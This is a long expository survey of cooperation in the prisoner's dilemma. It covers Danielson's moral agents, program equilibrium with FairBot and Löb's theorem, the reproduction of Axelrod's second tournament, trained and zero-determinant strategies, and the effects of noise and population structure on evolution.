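Some pairs of rules have no solution. In an example from Gauthier's lecture, Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away, and Brian wants to go only if Jane does. Whatever they decide, one has chosen wrongly. Two agents that imitate each other have two solutions, since both could cooperate or both could defect, and their rules don't settle which. Philipps argued that two reciprocal cooperators are in a worse position than two conditional ones. A conditional cooperator can safely go first because the other will follow, but a reciprocal cooperator that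 went first would leave itself open to exploitation.

Danielson built approximations of both agents that do cooperate with their own copies, but they still cannot reach a decision with some opponents. Philipps proposed a general default under which two players with the same rule cooperate if the rule does not determine what they should do. He noted that Danielson had already suggested a narrower version.

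Another approach is to arrange the rules in levels so that nothing can refer back to itself. Nigel Howard, an early student of conditional strategies, did this by letting players at each level respond only to choices at the level below. At the third level he found an equilibrium in which both players cooperate. One imitates the other's move, and the second cooperates with imitators and defects against everyone else, which amounts to reciprocal cooperation. But the players need different rules, and the theory does not determine who gets which. The number of rules also grows quickly. Philipps counts 2 at the lowest level (cooperate and defect), then 4, 16 and 65,536.

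Other researchers concluded that the original assumption was too strong. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection*, for instance, finds that complete transparency of decision procedures is logically inconsistent and offers a model of partial transparency that still produces conditional cooperation.

### Why no reciprocal strategy is uniquely best

Danielson argued that no single reciprocal strategy would be uniquely best, even if every pair of programs could reach a decision. He used a diagonal argument, which constructs a counterexample for any candidate. For any program proposed as the best, someone can write an opponent that reads the other player's code, defects if it finds that program, and cooperates with all others. Against this opponent, the proposed program earns at most 1 point, while almost any other program earns at least 3.

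Philipps describes such an opponent, a rule that defects against Danielson's reciprocal cooperator and cooperates with everyone else. People who regard the reciprocal cooperator as a monster might well adopt this rule. It would do badly in most populations because straightforward maximizers could exploit it freely, and Philipps thought it could survive only with the support of other rules. The diagonal argument therefore rules out a strategy that is best against all possible opponents, but one strategy might still be best against the opponents that actually survive, which is a question for evolutionary models.

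### Programs that reason about each other's code

Computer scientists later returned to the looping problem. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates in current terms. Each player submits a program that takes the other's code as input and returns a move. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect still meet this condition, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

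The simplest cooperative solution avoids running the opponent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a program called CliqueBot, which compares its own text with its opponent's and cooperates only if they are identical, byte for byte. Two copies cooperate, and nobody can exploit them. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy of a program of this type is enough to make it defect.

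Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. It might seem that two FairBots would wait for each other just as two conditional cooperators do, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the steps:

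1. Let A be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If a proof of A exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes A true. The formal system can verify this from FairBot's code, so it proves "if A is provable, then A".
3. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system proves "if A is provable, then A", it also proves A.
4. A proof of A therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

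Neither program has to run the other, so the loop never starts. A defector cannot exploit FairBot, provided that the formal system proves only true statements, because there is then no proof that the defector cooperates. Anyone who replaces FairBot with a program that defects gets 1 point instead of 3. FairBot's choice depends on what its opponent does rather than how the opponent's code looks, so it cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages.

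FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, as Gauthier's agent does. Barasz and colleagues considered this a flaw and designed PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators. This makes it a close counterpart of Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. Two copies of PrudentBot avoid the deadlock Philipps described because neither has to go first.

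A program can also run its opponent's code without looping forever. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. If two of them meet and ε is 5 per cent, the chain of programs running each other ends after twenty steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies that result, so both players cooperate. An unconditional defector gains a little when the FairBot cooperates outright, but averages only 1.2 points.

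Two well-designed programs might fail to cooperate just because their designers chose different solutions. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that the ε-grounded and proof-based FairBots do cooperate with each other. This makes the diagonal argument less worrying in practice, because designers don't have to agree on one best program for their programs to cooperate. Critch extended the proof-based result to programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length. Researchers have since brought language models into these games, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

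### From designed agents to evolved ones

Danielson had designed the agents in his first tournaments himself, so it was unclear whether evolution would produce them. In work published in 1998, he used genetic programming, which is related to the genetic algorithm but evolves whole programs instead of fixed-length strings. The offspring can therefore have a structure that neither parent had.

Philipps had already shown on paper how crossover could produce Danielson's agent. Each rule can be written as four letters, which give its replies to an agent that always cooperates, one that copies, one that does the opposite, and one that always defects. The conditional cooperator is CCDD and the bully is DDCC. Cutting both after the first letter and swapping the tails gives CDCC, which Philipps expected to fail, and DCDD, the reciprocal cooperator.

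This mating is unlikely in a population that plays only the prisoner's dilemma, because the bully does badly there. But a single mutation can also turn Gauthier's moral agent, CCDD, into the moral monster, DCDD, and selection favours that mutation while unconditional cooperators are present. Philipps thought researchers should judge the rules by independent moral standards and breed the acceptable ones, instead of leaving the outcome to selection for points. He also wanted them to make sure that the acceptable rules could survive in competition.

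Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, moved from rules to preferences. The economist David Levine had argued that neither self-interest nor plain altruism explains how people behave in bargaining and public goods experiments, because people also care how altruistic the other person seems. In Levine's model, a player values each point the other receives at

(a + λb)/(1 + λ)

of a point of its own. Here a is the player's own altruism, b is the other's, and λ measures how much the other's character matters. A player with a = 0.2 and λ = 0.5 gives a weight of 0.4 to the points of a generous partner with b = 0.8, and no weight to those of a spiteful one with b = −0.4.

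Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan had shown that many reciprocal preferences of this kind can survive evolution, and conjectured that fewer would survive if they had to compete with one another. Danielson tested the conjecture in a variety of games with agent-based models, which simulate each individual separately. Reciprocity was necessary for the best level of cooperation but did not guarantee it. In some cases the agents raced for the "moral high ground", which makes sense if others treat an agent better the more altruistic it appears. In other cases, preferences went through unstable cycles. When Danielson gave the agents explicit mechanisms for reciprocating, hierarchies formed in which some cooperators exploited others.

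These results agree with the diagonal argument. Danielson concluded that mixed populations persist, and that evolution does not settle on one ideal reciprocator. He expected reciprocity-based interaction to be complex, less than optimal and resistant to change. This is less hopeful than his 1992 tournaments, where cooperators competed mainly with amoral agents rather than with one another.

Others have continued to build artificial moral agents by different means. In *Artificial virtuous agents*, for example, Stenseke (2021) proposes neural networks that learn virtues from experience, guided by a reward modelled on Aristotle's idea of a flourishing life.

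Danielson himself turned to human judgment. With colleagues at the University of British Columbia, he developed online surveys about ethical problems in technology, including the genetics of human health and of salmon. In a later version, the N-Reasons platform, participants answered questions about the ethics of robots and gave reasons for their decisions, which made deciding a social process. Danielson argued that this led to better decisions than ordinary surveys, and that it rested on weaker assumptions because the participants supplied the expertise. Researchers could also run experiments on the platform's design. He still held that people can learn about ethics from machines, but the machine now collected and organised real people's judgments, so no programmer had to specify their values in advance.

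## The prisoner's dilemma tournaments and their modern reproduction

Danielson's diagonal argument implies that no program is best against every possible opponent, so winning a tournament depends partly on who else enters. Tit for Tat became famous by winning two tournaments. In 2025 researchers published the first systematic reproduction of the second, using the original entrants' surviving programs. Tit for Tat still usually wins against the original field, but it ranks far from the top in a larger and more varied one.

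### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod recruited mainly game theory experts for his first tournament and presented the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) as a primer on playing the iterated game well. Each of the fourteen entries played a 200-round match against every other entry, a copy of itself, and RANDOM, a program that cooperates half the time. Two programs that always cooperate earn 600 points each per match, and two that always defect earn 200 each.

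Anatol Rapoport's Tit for Tat was the simplest entry and averaged 504 points. Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi's program came second with 500. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) includes the full table of scores. The top eight programs averaged 472 to 504 points, and all were "nice", Axelrod's term for never defecting first. The best of the other programs averaged 401.

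Nice programs earned about 600 points from one another, so their order depended on how they did against the rest. Axelrod called two of the lower-ranked programs, DOWNING and GRAASKAMP, "kingmakers". Tit for Tat earned 597 points against each of them. James Friedman's program, which never forgives a defection, earned 207 against DOWNING and 307 against GRAASKAMP. Those two matches lowered its average by 45 points relative to Tit for Tat's, which is more than the 31 points by which it finished behind.

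*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reports Axelrod's second tournament, which Tit for Tat also won. The 62 entries came from people who had read his analysis of the first tournament. Match lengths now varied, and entrants did not know them in advance, so a program could not plan to defect in the last round.

Axelrod attributed the success of tit for tat to four traits. It is nice, so it does not start unnecessary conflicts. It retaliates, which discourages the other player from continuing to defect. It forgives, which helps restore cooperation, and it is clear enough for the other player to understand. It also never outscores its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the other player has.

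Rapoport and colleagues argued that Tit for Tat's win depended on the scoring and the format. If the first tournament had counted matches won, as most sports do, Tit for Tat would have won none and come last. They also tried a two-stage format, with three groups of five programs and a final between the group winners. Across all 756,756 possible draws, Tit for Tat reached the final 42 per cent of the time but won only 11 per cent of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30 per cent, and one by Stein and Anatol Rapoport won 25 per cent.

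Those two programs probably did so well because they exploited the match's known length. Each scored 596 against its own copy, the total for 198 rounds of mutual cooperation and two of mutual defection. Against Tit for Tat, each scored 600 and Tit for Tat scored 595, as would happen if the program defected in the last two rounds. Most finalists were nice, so a few points at the end of a match could decide the final. The second tournament removed this advantage, so the criticism is weaker there.

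Yamamoto (2024), in *Axelrod's Round-Robin Contest in a Classroom Setting*, repeated the first tournament with new programs written by members of a university laboratory who were beginners at the game. Tit for Tat did not win, but nice strategies did as well as they had in Axelrod's contest.

### Reviving the Fortran programs

Nobody can rerun the first tournament, because its code is lost. The entries to the second survive in a single file of Fortran, a programming language then common in scientific work, but the final code that ran the tournament is lost. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, made the entries work with a modern compiler and connected them to Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

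The Python program calls the original Fortran functions, because rewriting the strategies from descriptions could have introduced errors. In each round, it gives a strategy's function the round number, both players' last moves and scores, and a random number. The function returns 0 for cooperation or 1 for defection. Tit for Tat's function returns the opponent's last move, and the Python program supplies an imaginary cooperative move before the first round.

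Some details of the tournament were also missing. Axelrod used the same five match lengths for every pair, but his paper lists only four: 63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds. He gave the average as 151, so the fifth must have been about 156. He also did not record the random numbers that some programs used to choose their moves, so Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times to see how much the result depended on chance.

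Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns and had the highest average score, 2.88 points a round. Otto Borufsen's program, third in 1980, won about 31 per cent and averaged 2.86. With different random numbers, Borufsen could have won the original tournament. His program normally plays much like Tit for Tat, but it can also break out of mutual defection and cycles of alternating defection. Every 25 rounds it checks how often its opponent has cooperated, and starts defecting if the opponent appears to be random or very uncooperative.

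Most of the other results held up. Forty of the 63 programs (RANDOM included) changed rank, but usually by no more than three places, and Roger Hotz's program was last again. Axelrod had also found that programs' scores against five of the entries accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in their overall averages. In the reruns the figure was 96 per cent.

The largest discrepancy near the top was Danny Champion's program, which fell from second to twelfth. It cooperates for ten rounds and plays Tit for Tat for the next fifteen. After that it defects only if three conditions hold:

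- the opponent has just defected
- the opponent has cooperated less than 60 per cent of the time
- a random number between 0 and 1 is higher than the opponent's cooperation rate.

Champion's surviving code does not reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves at the start of a new match. Knight and colleagues fixed this bug before the reruns, so it could explain Champion's fall if it was active in 1980 and helped the program. It would have had no effect if Axelrod ran each match separately. Otherwise, a count left over from earlier matches would have made opponents look more cooperative than they were, so Champion would have punished them less, which would not obviously have raised its score. Axelrod may instead have used a different version of the program. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because Champion outscored the new second- or third-placed program in only one of the 25,000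 reruns.

### Adding new entrants

In the reruns, programs from the original field cooperated in 75 per cent of rounds on average, and only those in the bottom 14 per cent of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Entrants knew that Tit for Tat had won before, and many designed programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it.

Knight and colleagues tested how much this helped by adding strategies from the Axelrod-Python library, which contains 209 that were not in the original tournament. They tried every possible group of one to four of these. The table shows how often each program won.

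| Strategies added | Tournaments | Tit for Tat | Borufsen | Any new strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 72% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 61% | 37% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75% | 22% | 1.8% |

Tit for Tat's share is higher with one new strategy than in the reruns without any, possibly because these tournaments repeated each match 250 times, which leaves less to chance than a single run. The last column is more informative because the library includes strategies that easily beat Tit for Tat against other sets of opponents, yet almost none of them could win when most of their opponents were the original programs.

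In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Knight (2025) argued that this does not show Tit for Tat was strong. He thought the second tournament suited it unusually well and that generalising from the result is a mistake.

### The tournament of 272 strategies

When all 209 library strategies were added to the original 63 programs, Tit for Tat fell to 57th. Borufsen's program ranked highest of the original entries, at 16th. Eleven of the top fifteen had been trained with evolutionary algorithms or particle swarms. A particle swarm is a set of candidate solutions that move through the space of possible settings, each drawn towards the best settings found so far.

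The leading strategies cooperated with one another but much less with lower-ranked opponents, which they appear to have exploited for points. The winner, a lookup table called EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, averaged 2.80 points a round and cooperated about 76 per cent of the time, compared with a tournament average of 63 per cent.

Knight and colleagues also added noise, a small chance that an intended move flips. Noise hurts Tit for Tat because one accidental defection can start a long series of retaliations. With 1 per cent noise, average cooperation among the original programs fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and the ranking changed a lot. The next table shows the results for five of those programs in the different tournaments.

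| Program | Rank in 1980 | Original field, 1% noise | 272 strategies, no noise | 272 strategies, 1% noise | 272 strategies, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 28 | 57 | 70 | 69 |
| Champion | 2 | 44 | 85 | 126 | 156 |
| Borufsen | 3 | 8 | 16 | 25 | 21 |
| Dawes and Batell | 36 | 3 | 22 | 10 | 3 |
| Batell | 47 | 1 | 28 | 5 | 18 |

Mark Batell's program, which came 47th in 1980, won when the original field was rerun with 1 per cent noise. It cooperated in 61 per cent of rounds, slightly below the average, while Tit for Tat cooperated in 70 per cent. Another program, which Batell wrote with Robyn Dawes, came third among all 272 strategies at 5 per cent noise. So some of the more complicated entries may have been poorly suited to the 1980 tournament rather than badly designed. But noise is an unfair test of the original field as a whole, since many entrants would have written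 more forgiving programs if they had expected it.

### How the winning strategies were trained

*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes how the strategies were trained. Each evolutionary run started with forty candidates of the same type, such as lookup tables, neural networks or finite state machines. Every candidate played many matches against the opponents in the library, and its average score was its fitness. The algorithm kept the best ten, replaced the rest with recombined and mutated variants, and repeated this for up to 500 generations, with a mutation rate of 10 per cent.

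This is close to Axelrod's 1987 method, but with more than 170 opponents instead of eight. The lookup table also has 64 replies, one for each combination of six past moves. Axelrod's strategies used both players' moves in the last three rounds, while EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 uses a different six:

- the opponent's first two moves of the match
- the opponent's last two moves
- its own last two moves.

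The opponent's first two moves determine which sixteen of the 64 replies the strategy can use for the rest of the match. The table therefore contains four sets of rules, one for each way an opponent can open. The strategy can respond differently to an opponent that opened with two defections than to one that opened with two cooperations, even if their recent moves are the same. Axelrod's strategies lost this information after three rounds. Harper and colleagues found that tables using the opening moves generally did better than those without them, and concluded that first impressions matter in this game.

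EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 never defects first in these tournaments. It cooperates steadily with the strongest opponents and quickly retaliates against weaker ones that defect. In a sample tournament from *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, by Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), the strategy and its opponents both cooperated in 64 per cent of rounds. It defected against a cooperating opponent in 19 per cent and cooperated with a defecting one in only 7 per cent. These rates give it an average of 2.97 points a round, almost as much as unbroken mutual cooperation would.

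Harper and colleagues tested the trained strategies in a tournament of 176 entries, which they repeated 50,000 times. The top eleven were all trained strategies, and Tit for Tat never won. However, most of the opponents had also been available during training, although most of the training used an earlier version of the library that lacked several later entrants. The results therefore do not measure how well the strategies would do against unfamiliar opponents. The exploiters in Axelrod's genetic algorithm had a similar advantage.

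Noise changed the order here too, and at 5 per cent EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 dropped out of the top fifteen. An accidental defection in the first two rounds can make a lookup table misclassify its opponent for the whole match, and its short record of recent moves makes accidents hard to distinguish from deliberate tests. DBS, a human-designed program that models its opponent's behaviour and allows for errors, won about three-quarters of the noisy tournaments. A neural network and a finite state machine that had trained with noise came next, and both also did well without it.

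### Strategies that recognise their own kind

All these strategies were trained to score highly against many different opponents. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) trained three other strategies to take over a population in a Moran process, which keeps the population the same size. At each step, one individual, chosen with probability proportional to its score, reproduces, and its offspring replaces an individual chosen at random. Without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over completely.

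Each training population was half candidates and half copies of an opponent. Two of the three resulting strategies evolved a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves that lets copies of a strategy recognise one another. TF1 cooperates twice and then defects. If its opponent has done the same, TF1 cooperates from then on unless the opponent defects. TF2 uses a different sequence. TF1 and TF2 are behavioural counterparts of CliqueBot, which cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own.

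When two TF1 players meet in a 200-round match, the handshake lowers each player's score only from 600 points to 598, because both defect in the third round. Tit for Tat cooperates in that round, so it fails the handshake. If TF1 then defects for the rest of the match, it earns 208 points and Tit for Tat earns 203.

If one Tit for Tat player enters a population of thirteen TF1 players, it earns 13 × 203 = 2,639 points in total, while each TF1 player earns 12 × 598 + 208 = 7,384. The Tit for Tat player's chance of being the next to reproduce is about 2.7 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent if all fourteen scored the same. A lone TF1 player among thirteen Tit for Tat players has almost the same disadvantage, so the handshake protects a strategy that is already common but does little to help a rare one spread.

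The simulations covered 164 strategies and populations of up to fourteen. In populations of fourteen, TF1 was the second-best strategy at resisting invasion but only 46th at invading. The best invaders were strategies trained for high scores, which usually cooperate with anyone who does not defect first. The best resister was a human-designed strategy that, like TF1, uses a handshake. The third strategy, TF3, was trained with 1 per cent noise and evolved no handshake. It invaded better than TF1 and TF2 but resisted less well.

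The choice of fitness measure therefore affected whom the strategies cooperated with. Those selected for their scores against a varied field cooperated widely, while two of the three selected for taking over a population cooperated mainly with their own kind. Knight and colleagues suggested that this might be relevant to the division between insiders and outsiders in human groups, and to costly rituals that strengthen a group. The simulations give limited support for applying the result to people, because each population had only two strategies and at most fourteen members.

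### Zero-determinant strategies

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies, which can fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. Some of these, called extortionate strategies, guarantee their user a larger share of any gains from cooperation.

Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* gives the rule for the strategy Extort-2. Its moves depend only on the previous round. It cooperates with probability 8/9 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 if only the other player defected, 1/3 if only Extort-2 defected, and 0 after mutual defection.

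In a long match, let a be the share of rounds in which both players cooperate, b the share in which only the other player defects, and c the share in which only Extort-2 defects. Extort-2 cooperates in a share a + b of all rounds. Its rule gives the same share as 8a/9 + b/2 + c/3. Setting the two equal and simplifying gives

2a + 9b = 6c.

With Axelrod's payoffs, Extort-2's average score exceeds the 1 point for mutual defection by 2a − b + 4c, and its opponent's exceeds it by 2a + 4b − c. Twice the second amount minus the first is 2a + 9b − 6c, which is zero. Extort-2's average therefore always exceeds 1 point by twice as much as its opponent's does.

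Against an unconditional cooperator, Extort-2 averages 3.5 points and its opponent 2.25. The opponent cannot change the ratio of their gains above 1 point, and it scores highest by continuing to cooperate. But this ratio hurts Extort-2 when it plays a copy of itself. Each copy would have to gain twice as much as the other, which is possible only if both gain nothing, so they average 1 point each. The same happens in a long match against Tit for Tat, because Tit for Tat keeps the two scores almost equal.

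Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran a tournament in 2012 to test these strategies. Extort-2 came second of nineteen in matches won but eighteenth in average score. Another zero-determinant strategy, ZDGTFT-2, had the highest average score but came sixteenth in matches won. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. The same method shows that its average falls short of 3 points by twice as much as its opponent's does. When two copies play each other, this can hold only if both average 3 points, so they cooperate fully.

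Later tournaments confirmed the problem with extortion. In Harper and colleagues' tournament, Extort-4 beat about 151 of its 175 opponents but did not reach the top fifteen on score. ZDGTFT-2 came first, ahead of Borufsen's program and Tit for Tat, when Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to Axelrod's second tournament.

The evidence from evolving populations is less consistent. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart (2013) found that generous zero-determinant strategies can resist replacement in all but the smallest populations and can replace uncooperative strategies. In the 2018 simulations, however, ZDGTFT-2 ranked about 70th of 164 at both invading and resisting invasion in populations of fourteen. Extort-4 fell from 16th as an invader in populations of two to 145th in populations of fourteen. Those simulations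 used matches of 200 rounds and included strategies with long memories, while the theoretical results assume long-run average scores and mostly concern strategies that remember one round.

### Axelrod's advice and the revised list

Glynatsi and colleagues used the library to re-examine Axelrod's advice. They drew random groups of between 3 and 195 strategies and had each group play four tournaments, with and without noise and with fixed or uncertain match lengths. This produced about 45,600 tournaments. No strategy did well in all of them, so they looked for traits that winners had in common.

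| Axelrod's advice | Revised advice |
|---|---|
| Do not be envious | Be a little envious |
| Do not be the first to defect | Be nice if there is no noise or matches are long |
| Reciprocate both cooperation and defection | Retaliate readily in short matches and be generous when there is noise |
| Do not be too clever | It is fine to be clever |
| | Adapt to the environment, including how much others cooperate |

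Axelrod advised players not to be envious, meaning not to try to outscore their opponents, because a player can do well without beating anyone, as Tit for Tat did. Glynatsi and colleagues found that winners often behaved somewhat like extortionate strategies, though less consistently. The winners probably exploited weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones, as the trained strategies do. An extortionate zero-determinant strategy cannot treat opponents differently in this way, because it is designed to take the larger share from all of them.

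The case against clever strategies was also weaker than it had seemed. In tournaments without noise and with fixed match lengths, ten of the fifteen best strategies were trained. Two of the other five had an unfair advantage because they knew the number of rounds and defected in the last two.

The last item in the table was a new finding that, in most types of tournament, the winner's cooperation rate was close to the average for the whole field. This may help explain Tit for Tat's early success, because a strategy that copies its opponents cooperates about as often as they do. It may also explain why more tolerant versions, which retaliate only after several defections, did worse.

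These findings are correlations among existing strategies, and many of the wins come from the same trained strategies. The correlations do not prove that making a particular strategy more envious would improve it. A player also cannot aim directly for the average cooperation rate, because it has information only about its own matches.

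## How noise, population structure and design choices change the result

Tournament rankings depend on which strategies enter. The result of an evolutionary simulation also depends on how often players make mistakes, whom they meet, how they replace one another and which strategies mutation can produce. Brembs (1996) reviewed work on the iterated prisoner's dilemma in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* and concluded that changing any of the game's parameters changes the outcome. Simple arithmetic often explains the direction of the change.

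### One mistaken defection

Tit for Tat did badly when Knight and colleagues added noise to Axelrod's second tournament. To see why, suppose players A and B have been cooperating, and A defects by mistake in round 2. The table shows A's move followed by B's when both players use the same strategy, for four strategies. Generous Tit for Tat involves chance, so its row shows one possible sequence.

| Strategy of both players | Round 1 | Round 2 (A's mistake) | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
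|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD |
| Generous Tit for Tat | CC | DC | CD | CC | CC |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC |
| Contrite Tit for Tat | CC | DC | CD | CC | CC |

After one mistaken defection, two Tit for Tat players take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. Sigmund (1998) notes in *The Social Life of Automata* that this second mistake can restore cooperation but can just as well lead to mutual defection. In a long match, the four possible outcomes of a round become equally common, however rare mistakes are. Each player then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round, a quarter less than under steady cooperation and the same as if both players chose at random.

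**Generous Tit for Tat** always returns cooperation and forgives some defections at random. With Axelrod's payoffs, it can forgive up to one in three without rewarding deliberate defection. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points. If the victim forgives with probability g, the defector loses an average of 3(1 − g) points to retaliation in the next round. Defecting therefore brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be as high as 1/3. At that level, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before someone forgives.

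**Win-Stay Lose-Shift**, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and switches after earning 1 or 0. Suppose two players using this strategy are cooperating, and A defects by mistake. A earns 5 points and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both return to cooperation.

**Contrite Tit for Tat** keeps track of who is at fault. A player who defected without provocation accepts one retaliation and keeps cooperating. The pair loses 2 points in total, compared with an average of 3 under Generous Tit for Tat and 5 under Win-Stay Lose-Shift. But this works only if the players agree on what happened. If A wrongly believes that B defected, each regards its own retaliation as justified and the feud continues. Win-Stay Lose-Shift recovers from both kinds of error.

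Players with several partners can also let one partner's behaviour affect how they treat another. In *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) found that this makes reciprocity harder to sustain and requires players to be more forgiving.

### Nowak and Sigmund's simulations

Mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund wanted to know whether evolution would produce a forgiving strategy. Their first simulation, published in 1992, started with 100 strategies that differed in how likely they were to return cooperation and to forgive defection. Discover's *Forgiveness Math* describes how the result changed while they were working on it.

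In the first runs, generous strategies took over. Nowak then discovered that his own random number generator was biased and had produced strategies such as Tit for Tat too often. With a correct generator, permanent defection won. Adding Tit for Tat to the starting population, at a share of about 1 per cent, reversed the outcome again.

In those runs, defectors dominated for about 100 generations by exploiting more trusting strategies. Once few victims were left, the surviving Tit for Tat players did better than the defectors and multiplied. Generous Tit for Tat then replaced them because it lost less to mistakes, and it was firmly established by generation 300. Sigmund compared Tit for Tat to a police force that makes cooperation possible and then disappears. The simulation supports this account, but cooperation depended on a strict retaliator to get started, and random sampling did not reliably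 supply one.

In the second simulation, published in 1993, strategies could also depend on the player's own last move. Each strategy consisted of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round, and the program occasionally introduced a small group with a new random strategy. Runs differed, but Sigmund reports that they often led to a population dominated by Win-Stay Lose-Shift.

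This strategy cannot invade a population of defectors because it cooperates with them every second round, so it also needs retaliators to spread first. Once established, however, it has an advantage over both versions of Tit for Tat. After a mistaken defection against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 points and keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore cannot drift into the population, where defectors could exploit them.

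A permanent defector earns T and P in turn against Win-Stay Lose-Shift, so the strategy is stable only if R is greater than the average of these two payoffs. With Axelrod's payoffs, R and the average both equal 3, and occasional mistakes give the defector the advantage because they lower the cooperating pairs' scores more. A more cautious variant, which returns to cooperation after only 90 per cent of mutual defections, limits the defector to about 2.9 points per round but takes slightly longer to recover from a mistake.

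### The set of possible strategies

In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) measured how much the available strategies affect the result. Their populations had 100 members, who played very long matches and made mistakes in 1 per cent of moves. Cooperating lowered a player's payoff by c and raised the other player's by 1. Mutations were so rare that each new strategy either took over or died out before the next appeared.

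They first allowed only fixed replies to the other player's last move, which leaves four strategies: permanent defection, unconditional cooperation, Tit for Tat and its opposite. At c = 0.6, the population spent 62 per cent of the time in permanent defection and 27 per cent in Tit for Tat. It moved in a cycle in which Tit for Tat replaced defectors, unconditional cooperators replaced Tit for Tat because they avoided feuds, and defectors replaced the cooperators. Defection lasted longest because Tit for Tat needs two players to gain an advantage over defectors, while a single mutant is enough for each of the other two steps.

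If players can also respond to their own last move, there are sixteen fixed strategies, including Win-Stay Lose-Shift. At c = 0.2, Win-Stay Lose-Shift was the most common strategy at 26 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for permanent defection. At c = 0.6, Win-Stay Lose-Shift fell to 8 per cent and permanent defection rose to 27 per cent. The order switches near c = 0.5, where a defector starts to earn more against Win-Stay Lose-Shift players than those players earn with one another.

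Random replies had no consistent effect on cooperation. When cooperating required little sacrifice, they increased cooperation among strategies that respond only to the other player's move, because they made Generous Tit for Tat possible, but reduced it among strategies that also respond to their own move. Selection works only weakly against near-copies of Win-Stay Lose-Shift, and defectors can invade some of these more easily.

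The distribution of mutants also mattered. Baek and colleagues normally drew each new probability evenly between 0 and 1. When they favoured values close to 0 or 1 and also made mistakes much rarer, cooperation rose considerably at intermediate costs. A biologist would struggle to say which distribution is more realistic.

Rankings also depend on the strategy set, even without noise. In *Complete Classes of Strategies for the Classical Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Beaufils, Delahaye and Mathieu generated every strategy that fits a given format and had them all compete. Tit for Tat ranked first in a class of 8 strategies, 13th in a class of 1,024 and 31st in a class of 512 two-state automata. This method avoids hand-picking opponents, but researchers still have to choose the format.

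According to *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, selection can favour a single Tit for Tat player among defectors, but only in populations of intermediate size. Helping a competitor is a serious disadvantage in a very small population, and the first few Tit for Tat players rarely meet each other in a very large one.

### Neighbours on a grid

In the models described so far, any player could meet any other. In 1992 Nowak and the biologist Robert May placed players on a square grid. These players had no memory and either always cooperated or always defected. Each played one round with each of its eight neighbours and one with itself, then copied the strategy of the highest scorer among the nine. Mutual cooperation earned 1 point, a defector earned T against a cooperator, and all other payoffs were 0.

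Cooperators can survive here because those inside a cluster meet only one another and score 9. Whether the cluster grows depends on the shape of its border:

- **Along a straight border**, a cooperator scores 6 and a defector, who touches three cooperators, scores 3T. Cooperators advance if T is below 2.
- **At the corner of a small block of defectors**, a defector touches five cooperators and scores 5T. This beats the 9 points of the cooperators further out if T is above 1.8.

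If T is between 1.8 and 2, cooperators and defectors each advance in some places and retreat in others. The pattern never settles, but cooperators make up about 32 per cent of the grid on average. In a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, cooperators would die out.

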